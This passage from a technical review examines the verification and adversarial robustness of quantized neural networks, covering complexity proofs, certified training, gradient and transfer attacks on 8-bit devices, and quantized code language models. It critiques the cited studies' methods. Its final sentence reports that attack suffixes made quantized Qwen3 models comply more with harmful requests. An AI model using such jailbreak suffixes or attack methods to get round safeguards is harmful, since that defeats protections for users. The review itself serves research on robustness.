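Henzinger and colleagues also proved that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard if the condition to check can refer to individual bits. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, but perhaps only over an enormous time. Verifying a real-valued network against ordinary linear conditions is NP-complete, which computer scientists believe to be easier. Henzinger and colleagues concluded that the extra difficulty comes from quantization.

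Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, dispute this reading. They attribute the increase to the richer language for conditions, which can combine whole strings of bits. An ordinary robustness test uses only linear conditions, namely that no pixel changes by more than epsilon and that a given wrong class scores higher than the right one. They show that with linear conditions the problem is NP-complete for quantized networks too. It is in NP because a claimed adversarial input can be checked by running the network once.

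Even with conditions on individual bits, the problem stays NP-complete if the network is already stored in its final number format. The harder result applies when the format is a separate part of the problem, and its original proof uses numbers that are exponentially many bits wide, unlike those on a chip with 8-bit arithmetic. Henzinger and colleagues noted that their conditions were more general than those people usually check.

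Quantized networks are nevertheless harder to verify in practice. A ReLU has two straight pieces, so fast methods for linear problems handle it well. A rounded activation function has a separate flat piece for every permitted value, and Henzinger and colleagues explain that this makes those methods extremely inefficient.

More recent tools handle somewhat larger networks, but under different assumptions. In *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) verified networks with 30 to 5,120 hidden units and 4-bit to 8-bit weights. Their attacker changes the stored weights, for example by flipping one bit of an 8-bit weight so that 85 becomes -43. The method checks every such change over a whole region of inputs, but it leaves the activations unrounded, which avoids the main difficulty. The networks are also much smaller than ResNet-18,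 which has about 11 million parameters and was used to test many of the defences described earlier.

### Training for certified bounds

Developers can also train a network so that its robustness is simple to prove. Interval bound propagation replaces each pixel with the range of values an attacker could give it and calculates the resulting range for every unit, layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no permitted perturbation can change the answer.

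To account for rounding in this calculation, the verifier only has to round the two ends of each range, because a larger input never rounds to a smaller output. With 2 bits, a range from 0.42 to 0.48 shrinks to the single value 1/3, while a range from 0.45 to 0.51 widens to the range from 1/3 to 2/3.

Interval arithmetic is fast because it treats each unit separately, but this also makes it overestimate the ranges. If two units always have the same value, between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but the method gives a range from -1 to 1 because it allows for one unit being at its highest while the other is at its lowest. After several layers, the ranges for an ordinary network are usually too wide to prove anything.

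In *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (2022), Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues included the bounds of the quantized network in its training. Training follows the gradient of these bounds instead of the gradient of the loss on particular adversarial images, which should favour networks whose activations stay clear of rounding thresholds. They report that this method significantly outperformed earlier ones for training and certifying quantized networks.

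Training still needs an approximation because the derivative of rounding is zero, and a poor approximation can produce a worse network. Any certificate is still valid, because the final check calculates the bounds with the real rounding step and uses no gradient.

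## Ordinary quantized models on small devices

Most developers quantize a network so that it fits on a cheap chip and uses little power, not to defend it. For a microcontroller, they typically use a standard tool to round the weights and activations to 8 bits after training. Developers who want 4 bits or fewer often retrain the network with the rounding in place. Studies seem to disagree about how quantization affects robustness. *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023), a review, lists both harmful and helpful effects of quantization without adversarial training. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in attack strength, number of bits and quantization method.

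### Attack strength and the number of weight bits

Gorsline, Smith and Merkel (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks*, found that the same rounding can increase or reduce a network's robustness, depending on epsilon. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 100 units, rounding the weights to between 1 and 10 bits during training. They attacked these networks using white-box FGSM, with epsilon from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.005, and averaged the results over five training runs.

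On MNIST, extra bits raised accuracy when epsilon was below about 0.01 and lowered it when epsilon was higher. Gorsline and colleagues call this threshold the critical attack strength. They found it by looking for the epsilon at which accuracy varied least between bit widths. The critical strength was about 0.125 on a second task, classifying points from two interleaved spirals. The two thresholds are closer when the perturbations are measured by Euclidean length, which gives 0.28 for the 784 pixels of a digit and 0.18 for the two coordinates of a point.

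They explain the crossover by two opposing effects. More bits let a network draw a tighter boundary between similar classes, but a tighter boundary may also pass closer to the data. The spirals illustrate the first effect, because networks with very few bits scored close to 50% accuracy, about the same as guessing, even without an attack. MNIST is easier, and networks with 1-bit weights still scored over 90%.

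For the second effect they derived a geometric model, which they did not fit to the results. It assumes that weight precision determines how finely a network divides the space of inputs, that the pieces are equal simplices (triangles, in two dimensions) and that the data are spread evenly within them. The average Euclidean distance from an input to the nearest boundary is then

$$\bar{\epsilon} \approx \frac{1}{2^{\,q+1/2}\; n^{3/2}}$$

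for $q$ weight bits and $n$ input values, so each extra bit halves the distance. The same assumptions give a lower limit on the share of its accuracy that a network keeps under a perturbation of Euclidean length $d$:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{ordinary accuracy}} \ge \left(1 - \frac{d}{h}\right)^n, \qquad h = (n+1)\,\bar{\epsilon}$$

The limit applies when $d$ is smaller than $h$. For MNIST with 1-bit weights, the formula gives an average distance of 0.000016, about 17,000 times shorter than the critical perturbation. Gorsline and colleagues acknowledge that real networks do far better than the limit on MNIST, though the limit matched the results much more closely on the spirals. The model assumes that boundaries are about as close together as the weights allow, which training rarely requires. It also predicts that enlarging a digit from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels would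 bring the boundary 364 times closer. When Tanay and Griffin enlarged digits this way for a linear classifier, the perturbation needed to fool it instead became almost seven times longer.

The advantage of low precision at larger epsilons may be partly due to masked gradients. With weights of -1 and +1, a digit with 100 white pixels gives each hidden unit a total that is typically about 10 in size, even if the signs are unrelated. With ReLU hidden units, the logits are then typically about 70 in size, which is enough to saturate softmax on many images. With sigmoids or hard steps, whose outputs never exceed 1, the logits are only about 7. Gorsline and colleagues tried all three, and the ReLU networks with 1-bit weights looked the most robust. They mention gradient masking as a possible reason but did not run PGD, a transfer attack or an attack with rescaled logits. In the tests by Bernhard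 and colleagues, where the logits kept their ordinary size, rounding only the weights gave no real protection.

### Attacks run directly on 8-bit networks

Costa and Pinto tested three networks in the format used by TensorFlow Lite Micro, a common tool for microcontrollers. The tool rounds weights and activations to 8 or 16 bits after training. One network classified CIFAR-10 images, another detected whether a photograph contained a person (the Visual Wake Words dataset), and the third recognised diseases of coffee plants. Rounding to 8 bits lowered ordinary accuracy by at most 0.8 percentage points.

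The ten attacks included PGD but not FGSM. Costa and Pinto argued that gradient attacks cannot run directly on these networks, because the number of bits after the binary point changes within and between layers. They therefore ran gradient attacks on the full-precision original and tried the resulting images on the rounded copies. They ran the attacks that need no gradient both ways. These are some of the accuracies on CIFAR-10:

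| Attack | Original, attacked directly | 8-bit copy, attacked directly | 8-bit copy, images made on the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 24.7% | 87.5% | 39.6% |
| Square Attack, max norm | 6.1% | 82.3% | 29.9% |
| Boundary Attack | 7.7% | 6.5% | 69.7% |
| DeepFool | 6.6% | not run | 78.4% |
| Carlini and Wagner, Euclidean | 0.0% | not run | 75.7% |
| Carlini and Wagner, max norm | 0.0% | not run | 5.6% |
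| AutoAttack | 7.1% | not run | 9.8% |

The Boundary Attack starts from an image that the network already gets wrong and moves it towards the original image while keeping the label wrong. DeepFool treats the network as linear, steps to the nearest class boundary and repeats until the label changes.

ZOO did not lower the 8-bit network's accuracy at all when run directly on it, but ZOO images made on the original network cut that accuracy to 39.6%. The Square Attack shows the same pattern, which Costa and Pinto recognise as gradient masking. They estimated gradients by making small changes to the input and found that 88% of the gradient entries were zero for the 8-bit network and 70% for the original. Since most entries were zero even at full precision, either the changes were too small or something other than rounding had already flattened the loss.

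Costa and Pinto nevertheless conclude that 8-bit networks are generally more robust, because quantization moves the class boundary further from the data. They cite the Boundary Attack, which needed an average Euclidean change of 0.19 on the original and 1.38 on the 8-bit copy. But the length of a successful perturbation is only an upper limit on the distance to the boundary. The AutoAttack images had an average change of 0.17 before rounding, and they reduced the 8-bit copy's accuracy to 9.8%. For most images the boundary was therefore much closer than 1.38, and the Boundary Attack failed to find the nearest part of it.

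### Why images made on the original fool its copy

An attacker who has the original model can treat rounding as a small, unknown error in the logits. Let $m(x)$ be the original's logit for the correct class minus its highest other logit, and suppose rounding changes this margin by at most $r$. The copy is certain to misclassify an altered image $x'$ if

$$m(x') < -r$$

The attacker only has to use the original model's gradient to push that model's margin far enough below zero. The quantized copy's gradient may be zero or misleading, but the attack never uses it.

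Suppose $r$ is 0.5. An attack that stops as soon as the original's margin reaches -0.01 leaves the copy's margin between -0.51 and 0.49, so the copy may still classify the input correctly. PGD uses all of epsilon and might push the original's margin to -6, which would leave the copy's margin at -5.5 or lower.

This would explain the uneven results in the table. DeepFool and the Euclidean attack by Carlini and Wagner search for the smallest change that works, so they stop just past the boundary. Their perturbations are also small enough for rounding the image to remove them. DeepFool's average length of 0.08, spread over 3,072 values, is about 0.0014 per value, while half a step of an 8-bit image is about 0.0020. AutoAttack changed each value by 0.0030 on average, enough to round to a full step. The DeepFool images left 46.1% accuracy on the 16-bit copy, whose steps are far finer, so stopping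 too close to the boundary probably accounts for much of the failure.

Costa and Pinto attribute the poor transfer partly to gradients that point in different directions. They report a cosine of 0.00 between the gradients of the original and its copies on CIFAR-10 and Visual Wake Words, and 0.99 on the coffee images. The zeros are hard to believe because the 16-bit CIFAR-10 copy also had a cosine of 0.00, yet its accuracy under transferred PGD was indistinguishable from the original's. AutoAttack images also would not have transferred so well between networks with unrelated gradients. One possible cause is that many gradients were themselves zero, since software often returns 0 for the cosine with a zero vector.

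*AERIAL* reports much closer agreement for two networks, EEGNet and ShallowConvNet, that classify which of four movements a person is imagining. When the networks were rounded to 8 bits after training, the cosine similarity between their gradients and the full-precision gradients was 0.998 for EEGNet and 0.996 for ShallowConvNet. The gradient signs matched for 98.6% and 97.8% of input values, respectively. FGSM uses only the signs, so it produces almost the same perturbation on either version. Some of this agreement comes from the method, because the 8-bit gradients were straight-through estimates, which ignore the rounding steps.

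The transfer results do not have that problem. The study measures transfer efficiency, which compares the damage done by transferred inputs with the damage done by a direct attack:

$$TE = \frac{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{transfer}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{direct}}}$$

Here $A$ is the target's accuracy, measured on ordinary inputs, on transferred inputs and under direct attack. Transferred and direct attacks did almost the same damage to the 8-bit EEGNet, giving an efficiency of 0.994. Quantization-aware training, which retrains the model with the rounding in place, made almost no difference, with an efficiency of 0.995. For ShallowConvNet the efficiency was 0.979, and accuracy under direct PGD was 42.39% at full precision and 42.08% at 8 bits.

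FGSM would have led to nearly the same conclusion. PGD with 20 steps and five random starts lowered the full-precision EEGNet's accuracy by 0.06 points more than FGSM did at an epsilon of 0.001, and by 0.93 points more at 0.01.

Because the attacks used simulated 8-bit arithmetic, the researchers also ran the attacked inputs on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for devices such as robots. The board's predictions matched the simulation's for 97.8% of these inputs with EEGNet and 95.0% with ShallowConvNet. The board still ran some layers at 32 bits, and its 8-bit version of EEGNet took about twice as long as the full-precision one, although it was expected to be faster. The study covers two small networks, one dataset of nine people and one kind of 8-bit rounding.

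### Attacking a device without the original model

The attacker may have access only to the device. In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) object that Costa and Pinto used attacks designed for full-precision networks, so 8-bit networks may seem robust only because the attacks were unsuitable.

Their alternative closely resembles the substitute attack by Papernot and colleagues, with the device as the target and FGSM or PGD run on a full-precision substitute. Huckelberry and colleagues used 50,000 queries and started from large networks already trained on ImageNet. The substitutes agreed with the CIFAR-10 target on about 83% of images. These are the accuracies on 1,000 test images at an epsilon of 8/255:

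| Target | Ordinary images | FGSM on the substitute | PGD on the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 bits | 85.3% | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| CIFAR-10, full precision | 84.8% | 51.1% | 40.2% |
| Visual Wake Words, 8 bits | 86.1% | 73.4% | 75.7% |
| Visual Wake Words, full precision | 86.5% | 75.5% | 74.4% |

The attack is much quicker than searching for each adversarial image on the device. On three commercial boards, the CIFAR-10 queries would take between half an hour and 3.4 hours, compared with 9 to 136 hours for the Square Attack. The attacker needs only labels, but must be able to feed images into the device in place of its camera's input. In the tests, the attacker also had images from the dataset used to train the target.

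Huckelberry and colleagues' results do not support their claim that the attack exploits weaknesses specific to quantized hardware. PGD lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 47.3 points at 8 bits and by 44.6 at full precision, and on Visual Wake Words it lowered accuracy slightly more at full precision. They base the claim on a comparison with other attacks, which did much better against full-precision networks, but they took those figures from Costa and Pinto, whose attacks had different limits. The max-norm Square Attack, for example, changed pixels by at most 0.01, a third of the limit in Huckelberry and colleagues' tests.

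They are right that attacks which search on the device itself can make an 8-bit network look too robust. But the new comparison omits the transfer results that Costa and Pinto had also published. Their AutoAttack images, made on the full-precision model, cut the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 9.8%, far below the 38.0% in the new comparison, while changing each pixel much less. An attacker who has the full-precision model therefore doesn't need the new method. Against an attacker who lacks that model, the device's protection comes mainly from keeping the model secret, since the full-precision version resisted the substitute attack about as well.

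### Four bits and fewer

Rounding to fewer bits changes the logits more, so adversarial images made on the original model might transfer less well. In several benchmarks, low-bit networks also withstood direct attacks better. *RobustMQ* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested four ImageNet architectures with three quantization-aware training methods, each at four bit widths. Under FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack, accuracy generally rose as the number of bits fell.

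Xiao and colleagues ran mainly white-box tests, so masked gradients may explain part of the trend. They note that one of the three quantization methods has no gradient below its clipping point, which can make gradients vanish. They also describe accuracy under all the attacks combined as a lower bound on robustness, but it is an upper bound.

The same low-bit networks did worse on images with natural corruptions such as blur and snow. These corruptions are made without using gradients, so gradient masking cannot distort the comparison. *Recti-Q* (2026) also finds that 4-bit rounding after training reduces accuracy. The loss was barely noticeable on ordinary test images, but DeiT-small, an image classifier, lost 4.02 points of accuracy on sketches.

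*Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique, 2025) tested ResNet-34 networks on ImageNet against FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack. At small epsilons, the 2-bit and 4-bit networks kept more accuracy than the full-precision one, but their accuracy fell more steeply as epsilon grew. Gorsline and colleagues had found the reverse, with low precision helping only above the critical strength. The results may differ because Gorsline's study rounded weights, whereas rounding activations can erase small perturbations and amplify larger ones.

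Guesmi and colleagues also compared the two ways of quantizing under PGD with 20 steps:

| Network | Ordinary images | Epsilon 0.015 | Epsilon 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 79.28% | 8.02% | 3.21% |
| Rounded after training | 71.77% | 15.53% | 8.32% |
| Quantization-aware training | 74.92% | 58.63% | 52.64% |
| Full precision, PGD training | 78.25% | 75.3% | 74.53% |

The 52.64% figure is doubtful, because it would mean that quantization-aware training protects about as well as PGD training usually does. Li and colleagues found that networks without adversarial training had almost no accuracy left under PGD at any precision. The last row of the table also suggests that the attack was weak, because it shows 74.53% accuracy with PGD training, which normally gives only about 50% at this epsilon. Guesmi and colleagues did not check the result with a transfer attack.

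They did use transfer for adversarial patches, small squares whose pixels the attacker may change by any amount. A 6-by-6-pixel patch made on a full-precision ResNet-20 fooled a full-precision ResNet-56 on 84.17% of CIFAR-10 images and a 2-bit version on 75.21%. Rounding did little against these patches because it cannot erase changes that large.

### Keeping a robust model robust

The choice between the two ways of quantizing matters most for a network that has already had adversarial training. Li and colleagues found that rounding such a network after training preserved its robustness down to 4 bits, while at 2 bits the method failed to produce a working network. Quantization-aware training on ordinary images destroyed the robustness:

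| Robust network after ordinary retraining | Ordinary images | PGD, epsilon 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 90.93% | 0.00% |
| 8 bits | 90.48% | 0.03% |
| 6 bits | 90.28% | 0.13% |
| 4 bits | 88.95% | 0.10% |

The full-precision network also lost its robustness, so the retraining caused the loss, not the rounding. At 4 bits, ordinary accuracy was almost 13 points higher than with rounding after training, so a developer who looked only at ordinary accuracy would think the network had improved.

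Retraining with PGD preserves the robustness but adds seven backward passes to each training step. Li and colleagues also tried a method that needs less computation, in which the quantized network learns from the robust one without any new adversarial images. With 1% of the training data, it gave 47.93% accuracy under PGD at 6 bits and 43.42% at 4 bits. Costa and Pinto found that whenever adversarial training or another training-based defence protected their full-precision network against an attack, it also protected the 8-bit copy.

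### Quantized language models

In *Smaller = Weaker?*, Fang, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared 12 code-writing language models with their quantized versions. They changed the programming instructions by capitalising up to five random letters, replacing some words with synonyms, or translating the text into German and back. The quantized model lost less accuracy in 65 of 126 comparisons (51.59%) and the original in 54 (42.86%), with seven ties. If the 119 untied comparisons were coin tosses, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time, so the result is weak evidence that quantization helps. It is also not comparable with a result under FGSM, because the text changes use no gradient, have no common limit like epsilon and are not chosen to do the most damage. They are closer to the random noise that barely affects image classifiers. A deliberate search can give a different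 result. *Jagged Robustness* (2026), a small study of the Qwen3 language models, found text suffixes that made only the quantized versions comply more with harmful requests.
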